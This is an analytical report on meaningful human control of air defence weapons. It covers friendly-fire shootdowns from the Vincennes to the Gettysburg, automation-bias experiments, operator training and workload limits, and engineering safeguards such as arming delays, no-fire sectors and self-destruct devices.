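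Nayak and colleagues' scores for real cyber operations are more convincing than their one passing example. All eleven operations they examined scored well below the pass mark, and three runs of a language model, working only from the scoring rules and short summaries, rated them even lower. They gave a hypothetical defensive system a passing score of 0.91, but the three runs gave it failing scores between 0.80 and 0.82. They also note that defensive systems often lack a real-time override because speed is their purpose, and they leave open whether such systems need a separate pass mark.

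Sahoo avoids the weights by making the overall score equal to the lowest of its six components. If a battery's operator has no time, good records would not raise its score. The score is meant to change during a mission, and as it falls the system loses permissions, down to a safe state with no autonomous action. But the levels at which this happens are assumptions too, and Sahoo illustrates them only with an invented surveillance mission. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for robots and other physical AI systems, has the same weakness, with 22 adjustable weights and no data to set them. It recommends publishing the separate scores alongside the total and checking whether different weights would change the ranking.

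For the airfield, the separate quantities are more useful than any combined score. An inspector can measure how many seconds the operator has against each threat, how often crews mistakenly approve firing on friendly forces in exercises, and what the battery does when someone disconnects the link. A commander who learns that the operator has 50 seconds against a drone and none against a rocket knows which decisions to make in advance, but could not work that out from a combined score of 0.82.

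## Keeping operators able to intervene

An operator who has 50 seconds to check a drone can still approve a wrong shot. To use that time well, the operator needs information independent of the machine's recommendation, the authority to reject that recommendation, training in how the machine fails, and a workload light enough to allow a careful check. At the airfield, the operator could get independent information by calling the control tower about a missing helicopter. Looking again at the classifier's label would only repeat the judgement the operator is supposed to check.

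Official investigations into five shootdowns show how these conditions fail.

| Date | Aircraft | Weapon | Mistaken for | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | Iran Air 655, an airliner | Missiles from the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes | Fighter | 290 |
| March 2003 | British Tornado | Patriot | Anti-radiation missile | 2 |
| April 2003 | US Navy F/A-18 | Patriot | Ballistic missile | 1 |
| January 2020 | Ukraine International Airlines 752 | Iranian Tor battery | Cruise missile | 176 |
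| December 2024 | US Navy F/A-18 | Missile from the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg | Anti-ship cruise missile | 0 |

### USS Vincennes: the computer had the right altitude

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers III ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which destroyed the airliner 9 miles from the ship.

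Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The crew had misread the Aegis data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. They believed the airliner was descending at a fighter's speed, but it was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor. The Pentagon repeated these errors in its first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, it said the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet outside its usual corridor, whereas Fogarty found that it was at 10,000 feet, climbing and inside the corridor.

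Fogarty could establish this because the ship's computers had recorded the signals they received. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* describes the tapes, which show the airliner transmitting a civilian transponder code throughout. One operator still reported a military IFF reply. Fogarty's team thought his console was probably still querying the area around the airfield, where a military aircraft could have answered.

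The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and firing, all while directing a gun battle. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number on a small display, remember it and compare it with the next one. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Secretary of Defense afterwards promised to modify the displays and to test Aegis operators psychologically.

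More human control would not have saved the airliner, because people already made every important decision. A display showing the captain that the aircraft was climbing might have saved it, since this would have contradicted the reports he was hearing. Letting the computer decide would have removed the misreading, but a firing rule based on the airliner's course towards the ship and its failure to answer radio warnings could have produced the same result.

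### Patriot in Iraq: trained to trust the software

Patriot's task in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. It hit two friendly jets because it misclassified both as missiles.

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem, its base in Kuwait, late on 22 March when the battery guarding the base classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary. The Tornado's IFF had failed. The Register (2004) reported that the troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

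According to Shukla in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, the Royal Air Force's inquiry questioned the criteria Patriot used to recognise an anti-radiation missile and found the crew's training unrealistic. Missing communications equipment had also cut the crew off from the wider picture of the airspace. Nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in that area, so the crew could have paused, which might have given the system time to correct its misidentification.

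A person could therefore decide whether to fire, but their only information about the track came from the machine. The remedy in this case was better information. A radio link to someone who knew that two Tornados were returning would have given the crew a reason not to fire.

In the second case, the loss of the F/A-18 to a false missile track on 2 April, no one decided to fire. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado was shot down. When the false track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready but had not yet ordered anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. More human control would probably have helped, because approval mode would have required a separate order to fire and given the officer a few more seconds to doubt the track.

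The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, looked for causes common to the war's Patriot incidents. These included a third incident, in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The panel identified three shortfalls. IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems did not share their data well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but this war had few missiles and a great many friendly aircraft.

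The panel counted 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements with ballistic missiles. If Patriot had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. The actual number of chances for error was higher because several batteries could observe the same flight, and the panel put possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. Operators who had trained mainly on missile attacks would not have learned to expect so many false alarms.

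The panel recommended more operator oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing had already called for manual operation. The briefing also urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units", which in Patriot usage are crewed batteries operating without a link to their headquarters.

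### Flight 752: a human fired without permission

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 left Tehran on the morning of 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq. Iranian air defence forces expected retaliation, but the authorities had kept the airspace open to airliners.

Iran's accident investigators described the sequence in their 2021 final report. A crew had moved a Tor, a short-range missile system, and failed to realign it, which left its bearings wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner, which was to the southeast, therefore appeared to be approaching from the west. The operator tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. Procedure required the operator to wait for approval, but the operator fired without approval less than a minute after detecting the airliner, and then fired a second missile.

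A Canadian forensic team that examined the case found no evidence of premeditation. It faulted Iran's civil and military authorities for letting airliners fly during an alert, and it could not independently verify the account of the misaligned radar.

Better information would have been the surest protection. With a list of departures or a correctly aligned radar, the operator would have seen an airliner on its normal route. Automating the decision would not have helped, since software would have used the same wrong bearing. Stricter human control could have worked if the launcher had needed a code from the coordination centre to fire. But while communications were down, that lock would also have stopped the battery from firing at a real cruise missile.

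### USS Gettysburg: enough time and enough information

In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for air and missile defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. Houthi forces in Yemen spent the night of 21 December firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the group. Near the end of the attack, two F/A-18s that had been refuelling other aircraft returned to the carrier to land.

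According to Shukla's timeline, the Gettysburg detected the two tracks at 23:23 GMT and a minute later announced that it was engaging the first. About 40 seconds after that, it fired at the other jet. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

The cruiser's log recorded an average of eleven IFF failures a day in the preceding week. Five more occurred in the last five hours, and the crew did not report them to the strike group. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat information centre and did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. The link that shares aircraft positions was also unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship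 had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble.

With IFF down, the jets appeared on the screens as unknown, and observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had landed. But the Navy's investigators concluded that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). For example, the first jet had already checked in with the carrier for landing and was flying at 300 knots, or about 154 metres per second, well below the 250 metres per second of the cruise missiles in the airfield example. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

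The failure of authority is the most instructive part of the case. The strike group worked by "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander acts unless a superior objects. In effect, the admiral's staff held a veto over the cruiser, as an operator does over a weapon in veto mode, except that this veto was over people. After a call of "Stop shooting at us" came over the radio, the second missile launched within a minute, but the officer supervising the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. A veto over people, like a veto over a machine, works only if its holders can use it in the time available. Here they were too slow to stop the second missile, and the second jet escaped by manoeuvring.

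The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group for seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Its crew had a few printed slides from that day's strike briefing, but these did not include the plan for the defending fighters. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames the lack of joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for the duty to challenge a superior's mistake. Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*.

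Requiring more human approvals would not have prevented this, since the captain personally approved the shots. A warning on every console that IFF was down might have, because the crew would then have known that "unknown" meant very little. A crew member speaking up might also have prevented it. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives, but it has not published any measurement of whether crews now catch such errors more often.

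### Friendly fire in the Gulf in 2026

At least one more case occurred during the war between the United States and Iran. On 1 March 2026, US Eastern time, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to the US military statement in JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. In September, the Congressional Research Service still counted the three jets as friendly-fire losses (Valduga, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, 2026).

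The shots attributed to "air defences" may have come from another aircraft rather than a missile battery. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot mistook the Americans for enemies and fired three missiles. If that is right, a human in full control made the same mistake three times, and the case is evidence that allies need to share information better, not evidence for or against automation. US Central Command declined to comment.

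In a second case, an American F-16 crashed into the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, and Central Command is investigating whether friendly fire brought it down, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026). The pilot survived. Until investigators establish whether the aircraft was fired on, and by whom or what, nobody can say whether dividing the work differently between people and machines would have mattered.

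### What experiments show about automation bias

Investigators reconstruct a single event, usually knowing how it ended, while experiments can show how often people accept a wrong recommendation and what changes that rate.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Half had a computer aid that announced when something needed attention. The aid was usually right but missed some events. Students with the aid caught 59 per cent of those events, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges plainly contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges were always accurate. In a related simulator study in 1998, the same researchers found both kinds of error among professional airline pilots.

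Both errors are dangerous at the airfield. An operator may overlook a drone because the battery has not flagged it, or approve a shot at a helicopter because the battery has labelled it a drone.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn used a task closer to air defence, asking about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Some received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, described as either highly competent or less so, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. How readily people changed their answers also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be.

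The result suggests that short familiarisation courses are risky, because a crew with a day of instruction may be at the stage when it trusts the system most. It also means that a manufacturer's claims about its classifier can affect how closely an operator checks the screen.

These participants were students, airline pilots and members of the public, and none of them risked being hit by a missile they failed to stop. Fear could make a real crew check more carefully or fire sooner. In the Vincennes and Tornado cases it probably encouraged firing, because both crews believed they were the target. The experiments are good evidence that people neglect accurate instruments when a machine offers an answer, but they don't reliably give the exact error rate to use in the airfield's formula.

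### Has human control already become nominal?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that automation has already made human control in air defence meaningless. They catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. In their account, machines took over one task after another until operators only passively supervised the weapon. The operators' formal role was minimal, but it was impossibly complex in practice because they had to judge in seconds a process they could not follow.

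Bode and Watts argue more broadly that practice has set an unspoken norm for how much human control is appropriate. States never formally agreed that a few seconds of supervision is enough, but they have operated these weapons that way for decades. Diplomats in Geneva could write a strong requirement for human control, and militaries could still interpret it to mean what Patriot crews already do. Bode and Watts want treaty law to require operators, in each targeting situation, to understand how the system works and where it is weak, to have an adequate grasp of the situation, and to be able to question the machine's decision. They add that training is necessary but not enough.

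Defenders of these weapons reply that decades of use show people can manage supervised autonomy. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, with no damage or deaths from the missiles. More than 30 US warships have fought in the recent Middle East operations, mostly defensively. Militaries have also reduced automation after it failed, as the US Army did by ending its use of Patriot's automatic mode.

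Training and doctrine also seem to matter. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts the Army's reliance on Patriot's automation with the Navy's practice of leaving more decisions to Aegis crews. The comparison supports the view that organisations can keep human control meaningful, though the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet about a month after the study appeared.

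Bode and Watts chose systems that had failed, so their case studies cannot show how common the problem is. Nobody outside the militaries knows how often crews have correctly refused a recommendation. Bode and Watts's thesis also fits some shootdowns better than others. It fits the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown well, because the system fired before anyone had decided to. But the operators of the Vincennes, the Tor and the Gettysburg made decisive choices themselves, based on bad or misread information, rather than rubber-stamping an automatic shot.

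But the reply also has a weakness, because shooting down nine missiles out of nine shows only that the weapon works. The same result could have happened if the operators had simply agreed with the machine every time. To show that supervision works, a military would need records of occasions when the machine was wrong and a person stopped it. If it has no such records, Bode and Watts are right that the burden of proof lies with whoever calls the control meaningful.

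### Displays that show evidence

Patriot showed operators its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. An icon for "missile" shows what the system has decided, but not how close the decision was. A better display at the airfield would show the track's speed, height and climb over the past 30 seconds, the camera image, the last IFF reply and when it arrived, and whether each sensor is working. The operator could then notice that a track labeled as a cruise missile was slowing down to land.

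Experiments suggest that people cope better with an aid's errors when it gives them information than when it recommends an action. Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave people a simulated air defence task with an aid that supplied either information about a target's identity or a recommendation on what to do. Both helped about equally when the aid was right, but people who had received a recommendation did worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found a similar difference among pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, who were less vulnerable to the display's errors when it reported the aircraft's condition than when it told them what to do.

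More evidence on the screen also takes longer to read, so the 8 seconds for a check at the airfield might become 12. Designers can limit the delay by highlighting only what conflicts with the label. They could also ask the operator for a judgement before revealing the classifier's. In an online experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested measures of this kind, which force people to think before accepting AI advice. The measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. The experiment concerned food choices, so crews would have to repeat it at their consoles before anyone relied on the result.

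### Test tracks and training in doubt

Friendly aircraft should rarely be labelled hostile, and people are bad at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search images for tools, in a task modelled on baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Airports counter this by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and telling screeners afterwards whether they spotted them.

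An air defence crew could do the same with simulated tracks. In quiet periods, the airfield battery might show the operator a simulated helicopter labelled as a drone and record whether the operator refuses to engage it. The firing circuit would have to reject any simulated track, and the tests would have to stop when a real attack began, so that nobody dismissed a rocket as a test. Evidence from visual search supports the method, but judging a moving track under fire differs from reading baggage images.

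Classroom warnings are a weaker remedy. In a study of two-person crews, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that people trained specifically about automation bias followed wrong advice less often, but were no less likely to miss events the machine had failed to flag. Adding a second person did not reduce either error, which suggests that a second operator may not act as an independent check. This is consistent with the Gettysburg, where a room full of people did not correct the captain.

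Letting trainees see the machine fail seems to work better than telling them it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had engineering students run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis. Airfield exercises should therefore include mislabelled friendly aircraft, broken IFF and misaligned radar, in roughly the proportions crews will meet. Drills in which every alarm is real teach crews to trust the system, a habit the Defense Science Board criticised.

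Crews also have to practise refusing a superior's order. In an exercise, the commander could order the crew to fire on a friendly aircraft, and trainers could record how long it takes for someone to object.

### Limits on tracks per operator

The airfield's operator can check six drones in 50 seconds only by working without a pause. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested how many simulated in-flight missiles one person could supervise and redirect. Participants coped with 8 and 12 but did significantly worse with 16. Performance also fell when people were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

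If the same 70 per cent figure held at the airfield, an operator who needs 8 seconds per check should receive no more than one track every 11.4 seconds. In simple arithmetic, the operator could keep up with one every 10 seconds indefinitely, but would be busy 80 per cent of the time. The limit in a 50-second attack would fall from six tracks to four. These numbers come from a different task, so each unit should find its own limit by adding tracks in exercises until errors rise. Each unit also needs a set response for when the limit is reached, such as grouping the clear tracks or calling a second operator, because an enemy will not keep its attacks below that limit.

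### Measuring how often operators refuse

A count of refusals can mislead an inspector. Suppose the battery recommends firing at 200 tracks, four of which are friends. The careful operator from the earlier calculation wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the hostile tracks and correctly refuses 95 per cent of the friends, which makes about 14 refusals. The careless operator refuses the same share of hostile tracks but only half the friends, which makes about 12. From these totals, the inspector could not reliably tell which operator was careful, although the careless one approves ten times as many shots at friends.

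Injected tracks solve this problem because the inspector knows the right answer for each one. If the crew sees 40 simulated friendly tracks labelled hostile over several weeks, the careful operator should refuse about 38 and the careless one about 20. The same record provides the error rates needed to set the intervention threshold, and it would show if an operator who was careful at first had started to approve everything.

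No published trial shows that measuring refusals prevents fratricide. People may check more when they expect to answer for their accuracy, since Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students held accountable for accuracy made fewer automation errors. Commanders should avoid setting a target for refusals, because an operator can meet one by rejecting real threats. The figures to watch are the number of simulated friends spared, the number of simulated attackers let through, and the seconds taken for each decision.

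## Preventing a weapon from hitting its own launcher or side

An operator can save a friendly helicopter by refusing to fire, but cannot help once a missile has turned round in flight or a gun mount has swung the wrong way. Engineers guard against those faults with devices that do not use machine learning, such as a timer or a switch that cuts the firing circuit when the barrel points at the control post. Torpedoes showed the need for such devices during the Second World War.

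### Torpedoes that circled back

In March 1944 the American submarine USS Tullibee fired two torpedoes at a Japanese transport from 3,000 yards. A minute or two later an explosion threw a sailor named Kuykendall, the only survivor, from the bridge into the sea. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tullibee (SS 284)* reports that he was sure one of the submarine's own torpedoes had come back, because the crew knew where the Japanese escorts were. He inferred this without seeing the torpedo turn.

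The crew of USS Tang saw their own torpedo turn back toward the submarine. By 24 October 1944 they had fired 23 torpedoes on their patrol and hit with 22. The last torpedo curved sharply to the left, broke the surface and circled, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang (SS 306)*. The captain called for emergency speed and put the rudder over, but the torpedo struck the stern. *USS Tang (SS 306)*, a page by the submarine veterans' group USSVI, says the torpedo hit about 20 seconds after firing and 78 men died. Nine survived. A U.S. Navy war damage report also attributes the loss to a circular run.

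A Second World War torpedo steered by a gyroscope, a spinning wheel that holds its direction, giving the rudder a fixed reference. After leaving the tube, the torpedo turned onto a preset course and ran straight. If the gyroscope failed or the rudder jammed during the turn, the torpedo kept turning and could circle back to the submarine that fired it. The submarine USS Sargo nearly sank itself this way with a torpedo whose gyroscope nobody had installed.

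One remedy for circular runs is a device that stops the motor or disarms the warhead once the torpedo has turned too far from its launch heading. The destroyers' Mark 15 torpedo had collars to prevent circular runs, but the Navy never fitted them to the submarines' Mark 14. After the war, designers gave the new Mark 35 an "anti-circular feature" to stop it turning back on the launching vessel, according to an engineering history on NavWeaps, a naval weapons website.

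A turn limit can also help if a torpedo starts running inside the submarine. In a simulation described in the article *USS Scorpion (SSN 589)*, an officer named Fountain was told he had a "hot-running torpedo" aboard. He ordered full right rudder, because turning the submarine would turn the torpedo with it and trip the safety device. The simulation was part of the search for the cause of Scorpion's loss in 1968. That cause remains unknown. One theory is that the crew ejected a running torpedo and it homed on the submarine. A former submarine weapons officer who experienced a hot run in 1961, writing for the Naval Submarine League, rejects a torpedo explosion as the probable cause.

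As a general rule, a simple sensor that is independent of a weapon's guidance should be able to stop the weapon, whatever course or target the guidance has selected. If the turn limiter takes its heading from the steering gyroscope, one broken gyroscope disables both the steering and the limiter.

Tests can also miss a flaw if the test equipment shares it. The Mark 14 torpedo ran about 10 feet deeper than its setting, partly because its pressure sensor was badly placed. Engineers checked the depth with a recorder whose sensor was in the same bad position, so the readings matched and the tests missed the error. At the airfield, an inspector should ask which sensor each safeguard uses, then have engineers feed false data to the guidance and see whether the safeguard still stops the weapon.

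### Limits that separate friends from targets

A turn limit can be unsuitable for homing torpedoes, which steer towards sound and may have to circle while they search. Their steering can also take them to a friendly ship without malfunctioning. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, a history of wartime homing torpedoes, describes safeguards based on depth.

The Mk 24, an American torpedo dropped from aircraft to attack submarines, had four underwater microphones and steered towards the loudest side. If it rose above about 40 feet, a depth sensor overrode the microphones and took it back down. The torpedo could not distinguish a friendly propeller from an enemy one, but this limit protected friendly ships because they were on the surface and its intended targets were below. A version that submarines fired at surface escorts had a maximum depth instead, which kept it away from the submarine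 underneath.

These limits ruled out some legitimate targets, because the Mk 24 could not attack a submarine on the surface. Some danger remained, so Allied aircraft did not drop homing torpedoes when working with surface ships. Even so, one torpedo chased HMS Biter, a British escort carrier.

An enemy who knows about a weapon's safety limit can exploit it. Time's *Deep Hunting* describes tests of the later Mark 46 with dummy warheads, in which one torpedo repeatedly rammed a target submarine. The captain escaped by surfacing, because the torpedo was programmed to stay out of shallow water, where it might have attacked the ship that fired it. In a real attack, surfacing would have exposed the submarine to other weapons, so the limit would have been less of a weakness than the test suggested.

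The airfield's minimum target speed of 400 metres per second has a similar drawback, because it would stop the battery from engaging a slower rocket.

### Safe separation and arming delay

A warhead that explodes too soon can kill the crew that launched it. The fuze, the device that sets off the warhead, therefore keeps the explosive chain broken until the weapon is a safe distance away. US military fuze standards generally require at least two independent locks, each released by a different physical condition. One might open under launch acceleration and the other after a set time in flight, so that dropping a missile does not arm it.

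Wartime torpedoes commonly used a small propeller that turned in the water and freed the firing pin after a preset distance. This could not protect a submarine from a circular run, because the propeller measured how far the torpedo had travelled rather than its distance from the submarine. For example, if a torpedo arms after 400 metres and a jammed rudder makes it run in a circle 150 metres across, it will already be armed when it returns to its starting point after about 470 metres.

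Measuring the distance from the launcher avoids this error. *Torpedo Control* (Francois, Davis and Sandstrom, 1975), a patent assigned to the US Navy, describes a method that detonates the warhead inside a "safe-to-detonate volume", at a chosen distance from the submarine that fired it. The method requires a person or a system to estimate the torpedo's position, and that estimate can be wrong.

A timer has a different weakness, which is that it arms the missile after a fixed time regardless of how far the missile has travelled. Suppose the airfield's interceptor accelerates at 200 metres per second squared and arms after 1.5 seconds, when it is 225 metres from the launcher. If a faulty motor gives only half the acceleration, the missile arms at about 112 metres, where its fragments might reach the launcher. A fuze that calculates distance from measured acceleration would arm the missile at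 2.1 seconds, when it had covered 225 metres.

Designers also have to choose how long to delay arming. In 1943 the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance concluded that the Mark 14 torpedo's arming distance of 450 yards was too short, because most torpedoes needed 700 yards to settle on their course and depth. But a torpedo with a longer arming distance will not explode against an enemy ship that is close by. The airfield's interceptor cannot destroy anything within 225 metres, so the gun has to cover that space. Even with an arming delay, a returning missile is not harmless, because its weight, speed and any unburned fuel can still cause damage.

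### No-fire sectors

A no-fire sector is a range of directions in which a weapon cannot fire. In the simplest version, a switch on the gun mount breaks the firing circuit whenever the barrel points at something the crew must not hit, such as the ship's own mast. This prevents firing in that direction whatever the target is, even if it has been misidentified. However, a fixed sector protects only things that stay in the same place relative to the gun.

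In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff off Kuwait. Chaff is reflective material that draws a missile's radar away from a ship. The crew of the nearby frigate USS Jarrett had set its Phalanx gun to engage automatically, and the gun locked on to the chaff and fired. Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* says that four rounds hit Missouri from 2 to 3 miles away and injured nobody. The Navy called the damage superficial, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*.

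The two accounts disagree about what prompted the chaff. The War Zone describes a false alarm, in which a British destroyer mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a missile launch. Military Wiki places the burst during a real missile attack on 25 February. The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* confirms that one of the war's friendly-fire incidents involved a Phalanx, but its overview does not settle which account is correct. In both accounts, the gun fired at something that was not a threat while a friendly ship was in the line of fire.

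To prevent this, Jarrett's gun needed a no-fire sector that followed Missouri as the ships moved and extended as far as the rounds could fly. A sector that protected only Jarrett's own structure would not have been enough. The airfield gun's no-fire sector must also cover the full distance its rounds can fly. Its 2-kilometre range is the distance at which it can reliably hit a target, and rounds that miss may fly on to the village 3 kilometres away. Shells that explode after a set time reduce that danger, but their fragments still fall to the ground.

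### A target on a tow cable

On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx guns during an exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The crew was supposed to identify the jet first, then find the target and fire at it. *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* (Newdick, 2021) reports that the crew aimed at the jet instead. Both airmen ejected and survived. The first explanation was a mechanical failure in the gun, but investigators later found human error.

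Whether a simple safeguard could have worked depends on the length of the tow cable, which is disputed. US officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese defence official said the cable was 100 metres long. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, the target would have been about 23 seconds behind it by the American figure, or a little over half a second by the Japanese one. A 23-second gap would have allowed the ship to stop the gun firing by keeping its firing circuit open until the jet had passed. Half a second would have been too short for this, and the exercise would have needed a longer cable or a target not towed by a crewed aircraft.

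The cameras on later versions of Phalanx also help crews identify a target by eye, as Newdick notes, if there is time to look.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at the Lohatla training area in South Africa, an Oerlikon 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung out of its intended arc while firing, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen. The cause was disputed. Early press reports raised the possibility of a computer fault, and writers on autonomous weapons have cited the accident as an example of a robotic gun going out of control. South Africa's military inquiry instead blamed a mechanical failure in the system that turned the gun. The accident is therefore strong evidence that a gun needs a limit on where it can fire, though it is only weak evidence about the dangers of automated targeting.

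A cut-out at the edge of the safe arc could have helped under either explanation, provided it measured the barrel's direction itself and cut the firing circuit without relying on the gun's computer. It would also have needed a margin. If a gun swings at 90 degrees per second and its cut-out takes a tenth of a second to act, the barrel moves another 9 degrees while still firing, so the no-fire sector has to begin at least 9 degrees before the first person it protects.

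### Blind sectors

At the airfield, the village is 3 kilometres from the gun. If the village is 1 kilometre across, it fills about 19 degrees of the gun's view. Adding 9 degrees on each side makes a sector of 37 degrees, or about a tenth of the horizon. A drone that flies over the village straight towards the gun stays inside that sector all the way. Attackers who watch the gun for a few nights may work this out.

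The planners can cover the gap with a second gun 1 kilometre north of the first. When the drone is 1 kilometre east of the first gun, the second can fire south-east at it, on a line that passes well south of the village. This requires another gun and crew, and somebody must check that nobody lives along the new line of fire.

Sectors also depend on an accurate record of which way the battery faces. The crew that shot down Flight 752 had failed to realign its battery after a move. If the airfield's crew made the same mistake with its gun, and the software defined the closed sector by compass bearing, the sector would cover empty fields instead of the village. Fixed stops on the mount would stay in place relative to the gun, but they would also block the wrong directions if the crew parked the gun facing a different way. After every move, the crew should aim the unloaded gun at a landmark and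 check that the reported bearing is correct.

A missile is harder to confine than a gun because it can leave through an open sector and then turn, so it needs limits that apply in flight.

### Limits on area and time

A weapon system can enforce an area limit by comparing a position with a boundary, and a time limit by checking a clock. Both limits can block a launch outside what the commander authorised, even if every sensor indicates a valid target. Engineers have to decide whether the limits apply only to the launch or also to everything that follows.

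Suppose the battery's authority ends at 06:00 and the base lets transport aircraft take off then. An interceptor that averages 500 metres per second needs 20 seconds to fly 10 kilometres. One launched at 05:59:50 will still be searching for its target when the first transport leaves the runway. The battery must therefore make its last launch at that range by 05:59:40, or the missile must destroy itself at 06:00.

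The missile also needs to track its own position during flight so that it stays inside the authorised area. Even if the predicted interception point lies inside that area, the missile's seeker may follow something else out of it. A satellite receiver could supply the position, but an enemy can jam it or feed it false signals. Sensors that measure the missile's acceleration and rotation are immune to radio jamming, though their errors grow during flight. Over a 20-second flight, those errors should be small enough to enforce a boundary with a reasonable margin.

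Even with both limits, a weapon can hit a friend that is inside the area at the permitted time, so the safety of a closed area depends on the checks that keep others out. According to NavWeaps, a destroyer in one trial fired a Mk 35 torpedo at a submarine called Manta, and the sonar crews on both vessels heard a solid hit. The torpedo had hit something other than Manta, and nobody established what. The review board declared the run invalid, and some people wondered whether another submarine had slipped into the exercise area to watch.

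### Self-destruct and commanded abort

A weapon that misses its target should not keep searching for another. A self-destruct device ends the flight or run after a set time, or when the weapon leaves its permitted path. *Self destructive torpedo* (Google Patents) describes an electrical version. A heater connected to the motor warms a heat-sensitive switch, which closes at the end of an unsuccessful run. The device does not go off if the torpedo briefly breaks the surface, because otherwise a rough sea might destroy torpedoes that were working normally.

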